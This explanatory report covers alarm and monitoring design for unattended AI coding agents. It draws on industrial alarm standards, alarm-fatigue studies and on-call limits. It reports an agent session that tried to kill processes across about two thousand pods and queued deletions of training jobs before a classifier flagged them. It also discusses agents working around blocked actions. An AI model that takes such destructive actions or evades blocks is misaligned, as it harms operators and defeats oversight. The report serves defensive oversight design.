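# Alarm design for AI agents that run with nobody watching

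## Unattended agents and what counts as an alarm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. Each action is a tool call. Until recently, coding agents commonly asked a person for permission before a tool call. Many now work for hours, or start on a timer at night, while the people responsible for them are asleep or busy. This is called an unattended run, and a person responsible for responding when it needs attention is an overseer. Alarm design means deciding which events should reach an overseer, how quickly, and what the overseer should then do. Operators of refineries, chemical plants and power stations have worked on these questions for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

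### How an unattended run works

The scheduled tasks in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, are a representative pipeline. According to Anthropic's documentation, someone writes a prompt in advance and chooses the code repositories, the level of network access and the connectors, which are links to outside services such as a chat channel or an issue tracker. A trigger then starts the run at a scheduled time, on a request from another program, or after an event in a repository, such as a new pull request (a proposed code change that a person normally reviews before accepting). The service copies the repository to a cloud machine, and the model begins making tool calls. By default, it can read and write through all of the owner's connectors, and whatever it does through them appears under the owner's name. The run ends with some output, often a new code branch or a posted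 summary, and leaves a transcript in the task's history.

The stored prompt contains the agent's instructions, but under Anthropic's rules it can't serve as approval for anything that comes up during the run. The history page lists a run as successful if the session ended without a reported failure. Blocked network requests, missing tools and work that the model could not complete appear only in the transcript, so the page can show no errors even when the agent got very little done overnight.

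Some systems also place an automatic check between the agent and its tools. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reads each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After a block, the agent usually finds another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking a person to approve actions. If nobody is watching, the run then stops unless something alerts that person.

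Companies give unattended agents quite varied work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed three customers for Anthropic's own blog, so the cases are successes, but they give a fair idea of the tasks. At Nuro, a self-driving company, research agents work overnight on the scores the company uses to evaluate its driving software. An agent studies cases the software missed, drafts a proposal, runs experiments and tries again. One engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. At Gusto, a business-software company, unattended jobs compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes a third pattern, in which an agent runs at 2 a.m. every night, takes the top bug from a tracker, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request.

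A fault in the daily notes confuses somebody for a few minutes, but an agent that holds credentials for a computing cluster can do far more damage when it fails, so an overseer needs to be told about it differently.

### What an alarm is

The International Society of Automation (ISA) is a professional body that writes standards for industrial control. Its *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as an "audible and/or visible means of indicating to the ..." an equipment malfunction, process deviation or other abnormal condition "requiring a timely response".

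*Alarm Management*, a guide from the industrial-safety consultancy exida, explains what each phrase of that definition excludes. A limit that only writes to a log is not an alarm, because nobody sees or hears it. A message meant for a maintenance technician is not an alarm either, because it does not go to the operator. "Pump stopped" does not qualify where pumps stop during normal operation. A condition that does not require the operator to act promptly should not be an alarm. The British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), likewise asks that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

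The definition needs only slight rewording for agents. An alarm is a signal that something abnormal needs a response from a person within a limited time. A page is an alarm that interrupts the overseer immediately, at any hour.

Most messages an agent sends are not alarms. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* sets out the ISA categories for other messages, and these categories closely match what agents send.

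| Signal | ISA term | What it asks of a person | Agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | Something is abnormal; act within a limited time | Deletions that an agent has queued will destroy running training jobs within the hour |
| Approval request | Prompt | Nothing is wrong; the run waits for an answer | An agent asks whether it may email a customer |
| Review item | Alert | Something is abnormal; look at it at a set time | A run ended normally, but a blocked network request kept it from finishing the work |
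| Notification | Notice | No timely response | An agent has opened three pull requests |
| Log entry | Logged event | Nothing now; the record is there for later analysis | An ordinary tool call, or a blocked one that the agent worked around |

The approval request is the easiest of these to mistake for an alarm, because it needs a timely answer and a stopped run looks like one in trouble. But the agent is behaving as its owners intended. At Garner Health, for instance, an engineering manager told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, so an agent that stops before sending one is following the rules. A team that pages somebody for each such stop will wake people at night to answer ordinary questions.

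Circumstances can also move an event from one row to another. Anthropic reports that one of its long-running sessions tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. If a check like this blocks the commands and the agent moves on, a review item in the morning is probably enough. If the agent keeps looking for ways around the block, or nobody can tell whether the block held, the same attempt warrants a page.

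exida traces much of the overload in control rooms to the habit of using the alarm display for everything the operator might need to know. The 2016 edition of ISA's standard defined alerts but gave no guidance on handling them. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) fills that gap and covers messages to people other than the operator, which suits agent teams well, since the person on call at night and the person who reads transcripts by day are often different people. For the daytime reader, the natural destination is a review queue: a list of items that a person examines at a set time, without interruption.

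### The three documents behind the definition

Until the 1970s, each alarm took engineering time and space on a control panel, and somebody had to justify it, according to *Alarm Management* (2021), a set of training slides from the engineering company ABB. Modern control software lets an engineer add an alarm with one click, so plants acquired many more, a good share of them for conditions that were not abnormal. An agent can send a chat message just as easily.

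Three documents are meant to restore the discipline that the old panels imposed. ISA issued its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. It has since begun another revision but still lists the 2016 text as current. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted the ISA text into IEC 62682, now in its second edition. According to IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the effort is needed because investigators of major industrial accidents have often named ineffective alarm systems as a contributing factor. The oldest of the three is EEMUA 191, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999 and which is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). Users of alarm systems developed it, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

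Dunn and Sands (2020), writing as co-chairs of the ISA committee, hold in *How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program* that a company can succeed with the ISA standard, the IEC standard or EEMUA 191. They describe the ISA and IEC texts as almost the same. Both standards state what an alarm program must contain, while EEMUA 191 is a guide that also covers some of how to do it. EEMUA's short definition of an alarm leaves out the phrase about a timely response that the ISA and IEC definitions include. EEMUA conveys urgency through its definition of an alert, which it reserves for changes that may need attention "when time allows". For night work, where an unnecessary alarm can wake somebody, the ISA and IEC wording is safer because it makes urgency part of the definition of an alarm.

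The standards arrange the work as a life cycle. It begins with an alarm philosophy, a written statement of what the alarms are for, who is responsible for them and what rules they follow. The team then identifies possible alarms and rationalizes each one, which means checking it against fixed criteria and recording its cause, consequence, response and time limit. Design, implementation, operation and maintenance follow. Monitoring and control of changes keep the system from getting worse over time, and the team uses audit findings to update the philosophy. Dunn and Sands write that new plants usually start with the philosophy, while existing ones often start by measuring the alarms they already have. A team whose agents are already running is in the same position as an existing plant.

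### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

The definition and the life cycle carry over because they deal with a person's limited time and attention, which are much the same in both settings. Operations Engineer reports that trainers have already used EEMUA 191 in rail, transport and nuclear work. The physical assumptions behind the definition and the life cycle do not carry over as readily.

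A plant operator is awake and on shift at a console, and under IEC 62682 alarms reach the operator through the control system, usually on a computer screen or an annunciator (a panel of labelled indicators). An agent's overseer may well get the alarm on a phone on a bedside table, and ISA (2024) states that its annunciator standard is not for mobile devices. IEC divides the operator's response into detecting, diagnosing and responding. The first two steps may take longer than the third for an overseer who has to wake up, find a laptop and read the transcript of an unfamiliar run. IEC 62682 and the new EEMUA 191 both include material on remote alarms, so the gap between the standards and the overseer's situation is narrowing. But IEC leaves the management of operators out of its scope, so a team will have to look elsewhere for advice on rotas and on whom to call next.

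Plant alarms also depend on measurement. A sensor reads a pressure or temperature, and logic compares the reading with a set limit. Some agent alarms work the same way, such as those for money spent, hours elapsed or files deleted, but many of the most important ones depend on another model's judgment of whether an action is dangerous or departs from what the user wanted. An engineer who lowers a pressure limit knows which readings will now sound the alarm, but the effects of changing a judging model are harder to predict. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier after tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the old one had caught. The change was worthwhile, but nobody could have worked out these effects beforehand from a numerical setting.

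An agent can usually stop with less loss than an industrial plant. ABB's slides cite a survey in which one plant had 240 shutdowns in a year at a total cost of $8 million, or about $33,000 each. Pausing a research agent until morning loses a few hours of progress. Agent teams can therefore put a run into a safe state first and find a person afterwards, which a refinery can seldom do. However, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave things worse than if it had finished. The on/off switch in Anthropic's scheduled tasks pauses the schedule, which does not by itself make a run already under way safe.

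Finally, agents that share a model can fail together. Equipment in a plant can share a cause of failure too, but a fleet of agents may have the same model, prompt template, credentials and classifier in every run. Suppose that each of 500 runs has a 1 percent chance of needing a page. If the failures are independent, the overseer gets 5 pages on an average night, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and will see more than 15 on fewer than one night in ten thousand. Suppose instead that a single shared fault affects every run on one night in a hundred. The average is still 5 pages a night, but all 500 pages come on the night of the fault, and a team that plans for the average will not be ready for them. It is an open question how often real fleets fail this way, though an expired credential or a faulty model update would be enough to cause it.

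### A worked case

The examples from here on use the same hypothetical team, which schedules 500 unattended runs a night. Each run makes 200 tool calls, for a total of 100,000 actions a night. One person is on call overnight and is normally asleep. Two reviewers work by day.

Reading one night's work at ten seconds per action would take about 278 hours, so nobody could watch it directly. If the two reviewers did nothing else for eight hours, they would have just under two minutes for each run.

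Partial automation also leaves too many requests for a person to handle. Vorwerck reports that before auto mode existed, the engineer at Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90 percent of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to Slack for a person to review. That is sensible for one engineer at a desk, but with 100,000 actions it would leave 10,000 requests a night, or about one every three seconds over eight hours.

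Counting whole runs gives a smaller figure. About 10 percent of Gusto's session transcripts contained at least one action that auto mode had refused. If the team's runs resembled those sessions, which include plenty of attended work, about 50 of them would contain a refusal each night. In most of those, the agent would probably have found another way to proceed, and a log entry would be enough. A few might belong in the review queue, and on some nights perhaps one would justify waking the person on call.

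## How people respond to frequent and mostly false alarms

Sending all 50 of those refusals to the person on call would make the one that matters easier to miss, because people who receive many alarms, most of them false, stop looking at them closely. Researchers have documented this in hospitals, security centres and laboratories, and in 2026 Anthropic measured something similar in people who approve a coding agent's commands.

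### Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts

Permission prompts are approval requests, not alarms, but they also require people to notice a rare dangerous item among many harmless ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the decisions that auto mode's second model, a classifier, made on the same commands.

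The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to a team that already has an automatic check and is considering adding a human reviewer after it. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about 5 percent. A reviewer who caught the same share would have raised the total caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. But the testers were answering every prompt, and a reviewer who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better.

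The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so people in this setting almost certainly approved most of what they should have refused. It's much less certain how well the figure describes people guarding their own systems. The testers had no code, data or customers to lose and may not have cared much whether a command would wipe a disposable environment, so 13.6 percent may be too low for a real owner. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, which would make the figure too high.

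The fall from 17 to 5 percent needs more caution. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people rather than from the same people early and late. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the command's position. If it did not, the late group may contain more people who click quickly and so get through more prompts. Anthropic also sells the classifier. The test used plainly dangerous commands, so it does not measure how the classifier performs on ordinary traffic.

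### What people do with prompts in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Users' settings are stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have either run the tool in a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

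Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, and the sample included only accounts that share data for training and analysis, so some of the gap may come from differences in the users and their work.

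Other researchers have studied why people approve agents' requests so readily. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems, and finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tool that relaxes its checks because the user "always says yes" could therefore be responding to the user's fatigue rather than their preference.

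Users reject 39 percent of the plans an agent presents for a whole task, but only 3 percent of permission prompts. A plan usually comes before the work, is written in ordinary language, and settles many decisions at once. Anthropic's figures show that users will read and refuse something from the agent when it seems worth reading. They do not show how often users catch dangerous plans, because people also reject plans when they want a different approach or have changed their minds, and the figures do not separate out the dangerous ones.

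### Four causes under one name

People commonly use the term "alarm fatigue" for at least four different problems. A person may receive more alarms than they can handle. Most of the alarms may be false. The real event may be so rare that a person searching for it stops expecting it. Or the person may have been watching for too long.

The causes often occur together. Anthropic's late testers had answered many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, over a long session in which danger appeared once, so the experiment does not show which of these lowered their catch rate. Older research separates the causes better, which matters because each one needs a different design change.

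### Too many alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every patient-monitor alarm in five hospital intensive care units for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. That is 187 audible alarms a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. Nurses often look after more than one patient.

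A few patients caused many of the alarms. One had a lasting irregular heartbeat and a heart rate that hovered around the default limit of 130 beats a minute. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Another accounted for 45 percent of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that the researchers checked by hand, largely because most of the electrodes had a weak signal, although one had a usable signal throughout.

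Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. For responses, the best large dataset here is in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). It covers 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million on-screen reminders (to give a vaccine or order a test, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts.

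Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats (the same reminder for the same patient within a year) was associated with a further 10 percent drop in acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88 percent of its repeats, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9 percent.

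Ancker and colleagues also found little evidence for the popular idea that people respond less to any alert over time. Of six new reminders, only one showed an early peak in responses and then a decline, and that was a flu-vaccine reminder, which becomes less useful late in the season. But six is a small sample, and they cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response rate to one kind of alert fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Their own study is also observational. Clinicians who get more reminders tend to have sicker patients, and many overrides are correct.

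Recent reviews have not settled the size of the effect. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined patient-monitoring alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, such as staff ignoring alarms or switching them off, but 14 reported positive ones. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that a heavier alarm load brings more fatigue, but they have not established how much more and have no agreed way to measure fatigue.

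The evidence favors cutting repeated alarms first. An agent that retries a blocked command forty times should produce one item for the overseer, with a count attached. If a single run or rule causes a large share of the alarms, somebody should fix that source or change its limit before changing the rest of the system. A cap on the total number of alarms makes sense only after these steps, because a cap alone may drop a new alarm while keeping repeats of an old one.

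### Too few true alarms

A short list of alarms can still be worthless if nearly all of them are false. Drew and colleagues had four nurse scientists judge the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms, and 88.8 percent were false. Even true alarms often required no action. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm. Of these, 502 were true, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode without help. Among the other 168, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Excluding the 334 alarms from that one patient, about one in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms needed treatment.

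People tend to act on a signal about as often as acting on it proves useful, which psychologists call probability matching. Ancker and colleagues suggest that this may explain how clinicians treat alerts. Suppose the hypothetical team pages its overseer for all 50 runs that contain a refusal, and only one of them needs a person. An overseer who matches the odds answers one page in 50, so if the pages all look alike, the chance of answering the right one is 2 percent. With two pages a night, one of them real, the same habit gives a 50 percent chance. The overseer also has a practical reason to ignore most of the 50, since answering them all at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours. According to work by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), which Ancker and colleagues cite, a high rate of false alarms can also worsen a person's performance on whatever task the alarms interrupt.

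In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres, where analysts check alarms about possible attacks on computer networks. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. One survey respondent also reported one real threat in every 100 alerts, but another reported 50 in every 200.

When the interviewers asked what "false" meant, several analysts distinguished alarms raised in error from what one called benign triggers, where the detector works correctly but the activity has a legitimate reason. One company knowingly ran old versions of Java, which its detector correctly flagged. Another sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts said most of the alarms they dismissed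 were benign triggers.

Benign triggers need context, such as a record that this agent deletes its own scratch files every night or that the finance team approved a certain transfer, because a better detector will not remove them. Detector errors need a better rule or model. A team that records both as "false positive" will not know which to work on, so whoever closes an alarm should note which it was.

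The analysts who served outside customers described pressure to pass on anything suspicious, for fear of seeming incompetent or incurring fines. Passing everything on protects the sender but leaves the receiver to work out which alarms are real. Alahmadi and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with the retailer Target, where a new detection tool spotted malware stealing customers' card data in 2013. Staff in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

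Higher precision probably helps, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Some of that fall occurred because removing alerts that people always override lowers the rate even if nobody pays more attention to the rest. How often and how fast people respond to the remaining true alarms is a better measure. Asking staff whether they feel fatigued can also mislead. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some clinicians reported little fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

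### Rare events

A reviewer can open every item on a list and still miss the dangerous one, because dangerous items are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with visual search, a task in which people look for a target among similar objects. When they cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

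In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from other things, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. When targets became rare, sensitivity barely changed (a standardized difference of 0.13, which chance could explain), but the criterion rose sharply (1.80). Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that the true average is lower. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners showed no reliable difference from novices.

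The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, presumably because repeatedly hearing that "no" was correct confirmed that targets were rare. Reviewers of agents may learn much the same thing informally. When they approve an action and nothing bad happens, they approve the next one a little more easily.

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in these experiments had targets in 2 to 5 percent of displays. If ten of the hypothetical team's 100,000 nightly actions were dangerous, the rate would be 0.01 percent. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes results closer to that rate. Players of a game searched for 78 kinds of illegal item and spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the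 time. All of these results come from searching pictures, and reading a transcript is a different task, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

The obvious remedies have done poorly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including showing searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at and splitting the display in half. Results were mixed for having two people search and for making people wait before they answer. Becker and colleagues count waiting among the failures, but Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which it helped. Adding an "are you sure?" box with a countdown to an approval prompt may therefore not help.

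Making targets seem less rare has worked better. Becker and colleagues planted known targets in the task, and people missed fewer of the real ones, but mainly when the planted targets resembled the real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier experiment, short bursts of frequent targets also raised the number of false alarms.

Changing the question people are asked can also reduce misses. Becker and colleagues describe a study that asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present, and found that people no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. They consider this impractical for an airport, since it picks out something in every bag. But a daytime reviewer has a fixed amount of time to fill anyway, and could be asked which three of thirty runs look worst. When another team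 added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target, the misses came back. Comparing runs can therefore help a reviewer choose which ones to read closely, but the reviewer still has to read them.

More broadly, software should replace people in searching raw activity for rare events, and people should see a short list in which real problems are reasonably common.

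### Long watches

Attention also lapses over time, whatever is on the screen. In the classic vigilance experiments, people waited for a brief signal that they couldn't go back to if they missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, in which the image stays up until the expert moves on. Watching an agent's actions scroll past in real time resembles the vigilance task, while reading a finished transcript resembles screening.

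The two may still share a mechanism. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, telling a reviewer to look harder will do little, because people don't notice when their minds have wandered.

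The overseer on call avoids this problem because they are paged and don't have to watch. The two daytime reviewers are more at risk, since reading agents' work can easily fill a day. Working in short sittings, switching tasks between them and swapping queues should all help, although none of these studies establishes a safe length for a sitting. A team can try to find its own safe length by comparing what reviewers catch early and late in a sitting, ideally with the items shuffled to make the comparison fair.

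### Whether people can review agents at scale

Some security leaders conclude from experiences like these that human approval is a poor safeguard for agents. Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argues that people asked to approve one action after another start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to the technology news site The Next Web. He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, misses a real emergency. Amazon's alternative is to give every agent its own identity, limit what it can do, and hold the person who deployed it responsible for the result, even if that person did not approve each step.

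The positions of Google, Microsoft and IBM differ, although The Next Web presents all three as agreeing with him. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud described a defence that AI leads and people oversee. IBM called for human accountability at every stage of development and warned that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", where approvals exist mainly so that somebody can take the blame.

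Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial-technology company Infineo, says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that his small team's coding agents can produce dozens of pull requests a day. A person has to approve each one, and he expects people to end up rubber-stamping them. He is building other agents to sort the requests and tell a person what to look at and whom to call. He would still require a person for anything the company cannot undo.

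Brandwine and Garcia draw on experience rather than measurements, but Anthropic's experiment supports them on the narrow point of approving commands one by one. People can still be useful reviewers. Users who approve 97 percent of commands reject 39 percent of plans, and 18 of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey agreed that a person is needed to detect security events and do the first analysis. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The natural response to Brandwine is to ask people to make fewer, larger decisions.

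People can become less strict even about larger decisions, such as whether to accept a pull request. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people over about seven months. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same repositories, approval of pull requests written by people fell between January and June 2025, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

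Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation but cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They take the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers put in less effort, but better code would also attract fewer comments. However, approval tracked the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed much more closely than it tracked the date, and improvements to the agents should have appeared as an effect of date. Even if habituation explains the whole change, approving 42 percent of what comes in is still far from approving 97 percent.

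So larger decisions slow the decline but may not prevent it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking any long unbroken run of approvals by one reviewer, and showing reviewers their own approval trend next to the defects found later. The hypothetical team could do all three with two reviewers and a spreadsheet. It should also write each request as a decision about consequences, stating what the agent would do, what that would change, and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends, whether anyone could undo it.

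## Setting how many alarms an overseer may receive

Before a team decides which events deserve an alarm, it needs to know how many alarms its people can handle, because almost any proposed alarm looks reasonable on its own. This alarm budget is the number of pages and review items that the overseers can deal with properly in a given period. The limits published for control rooms since 1999 are a natural place to start, although a person on call can't use them unchanged.

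### Targets for control rooms

Most plants take their targets from EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 or IEC 62682. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) lists the usual targets and typical action limits, above which a plant should look for the cause. The table shows them beside actual rates from the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), whose figures come from the software company Matrikon.

| Per operator | Target | Action limit | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other plants |
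|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | above 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Average alarms per day | under 288 | above 432 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | above 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | above 5% | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The actual rates are rough. A power plant with 2,000 alarms a day would average about 14 every ten minutes, not 8, so the two rows cannot describe quite the same data. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, gives a lower industry average of two to four per ten minutes. Action limits also vary. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, rates anything above two per ten minutes as poor and sets the limit for alarm floods at 2.5 percent of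 the time.

An average alarm rate can look acceptable even if the operator is overloaded for some hours. One plant in VanCamp's article averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, which is over the target of 12 but under the action limit of 18. During floods (roughly, more than ten alarms in ten minutes) the rate was 100.7 an hour, and the rest of the time it was 7.9. These rates imply that the plant spent about 9 percent of its time in flood, nearly twice the action limit for time in flood.

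Some experienced engineers doubted that any plant could meet such targets. *Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices" in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009) describes how the ASM Consortium, an industry group, checked this using 90 months of data from 37 operator consoles. Sites could reach the average rate and keep to it. But no console stayed under ten alarms per ten minutes throughout, and 60 percent had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100. The consortium did not test whether operators who get one alarm every ten minutes miss fewer of them than operators who get three.

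### Where the numbers come from

The targets go back to a survey that HSE commissioned in the 1990s. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reports findings on how chemical and power plants managed alarms, with performance data and accounts of how some plants had improved. A survey like this can show plants' alarm rates and which plants seem to cope, but it can't establish the rate at which people start to miss alarms, because nobody varied the rate and measured the effect.

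EEMUA 191 appeared a year later and, according to Atkinson, draws substantially on the HSE report. The ISA and IEC standards built on EEMUA 191, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. VanCamp, a voting member of the ISA committee, writes that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees and still need research to validate them.

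Atkinson shows, using a different metric, how a provisional number can come to be treated as established. Bransby and Jenkinson had proposed a score for how useful operators find their alarms, with weightings they called "fairly arbitrary". The first edition of EEMUA 191 added a target for the score and warned that the target came from industrial experience, not theory. The third edition kept the target but dropped the warning. When Atkinson had operators rate identical alarms in a simulator, their agreement was below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

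A limit of one alarm every ten minutes has some rationale, because the IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to take about that long, on average, to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before being ready for the next alarm. An experiment with professional operators suggests that the work itself can go much faster. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, reports that they averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. A queue began to form at 30 alarms in ten minutes, a rate that leaves only 20 seconds for each.

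The ten-minute and 20-second figures probably measure different things, because the longer one includes waiting for the plant to respond. But the right alarm rate depends so heavily on handling time that a rate from one setting is of little use in another. The IChemE Safety Centre likewise says that its own bands suit large plants with a central control room and that other industries would have to recalibrate them.

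### Why a console rate does not suit a person on call

One alarm every ten minutes would page the overseer 48 times in an eight-hour night. If each alarm took 30 minutes to handle, that would be 24 hours of work. Even at a tenth of that rate, the overseer would be paged about five times a night and get little sleep.

Alarm limits written for operators on shift use the wrong unit for on-call overseers, as well as the wrong number. An operator on shift loses roughly the time it takes to handle the alarm. An overseer paged at night also loses the time it takes to wake up and get back to sleep. Five pages within one hour may therefore do less harm than five spread over the night, although the nightly average is the same. A limit for on-call work should count separate interruptions per shift.

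### Google's limit of two incidents a shift

Google's *Being On-Call* sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour on-call shift for the site reliability engineers who keep services such as Search and Gmail running. The limit is two because an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the root cause, repairing the damage, writing a report on what went wrong and fixing the underlying bugs.

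An incident here includes every alert with the same root cause, so two incidents could produce twenty pages. Google tells its teams to group related alerts and aim for about one alert per incident. A team that limits incidents without grouping alerts has not limited the number of interruptions.

Two incidents is also the maximum for a bad shift. Google wants the median to be zero, because a component that pages somebody every day leaves no room for other failures. If incidents arrive independently and average two a night, the overseer will get more than two on about a third of nights. For at least half of all nights to have no incidents, the average has to be below about 0.7, and at that rate the overseer gets more than two on only one night in thirty.

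Much of the six hours is follow-up that can wait until morning, but somebody still has to do it. Two incidents every night would create up to 12 hours of follow-up a day.

The six-hour figure is Google's average for its own services, and an incident with an agent could easily take less time or more. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson describes the cap as a fatigue limit and part of Google's culture, and cautions that Google's practice is not necessarily right for everyone. The cap is still a better starting point than a console rate, because it accounts for the effects of an interruption over the whole shift and the day after.

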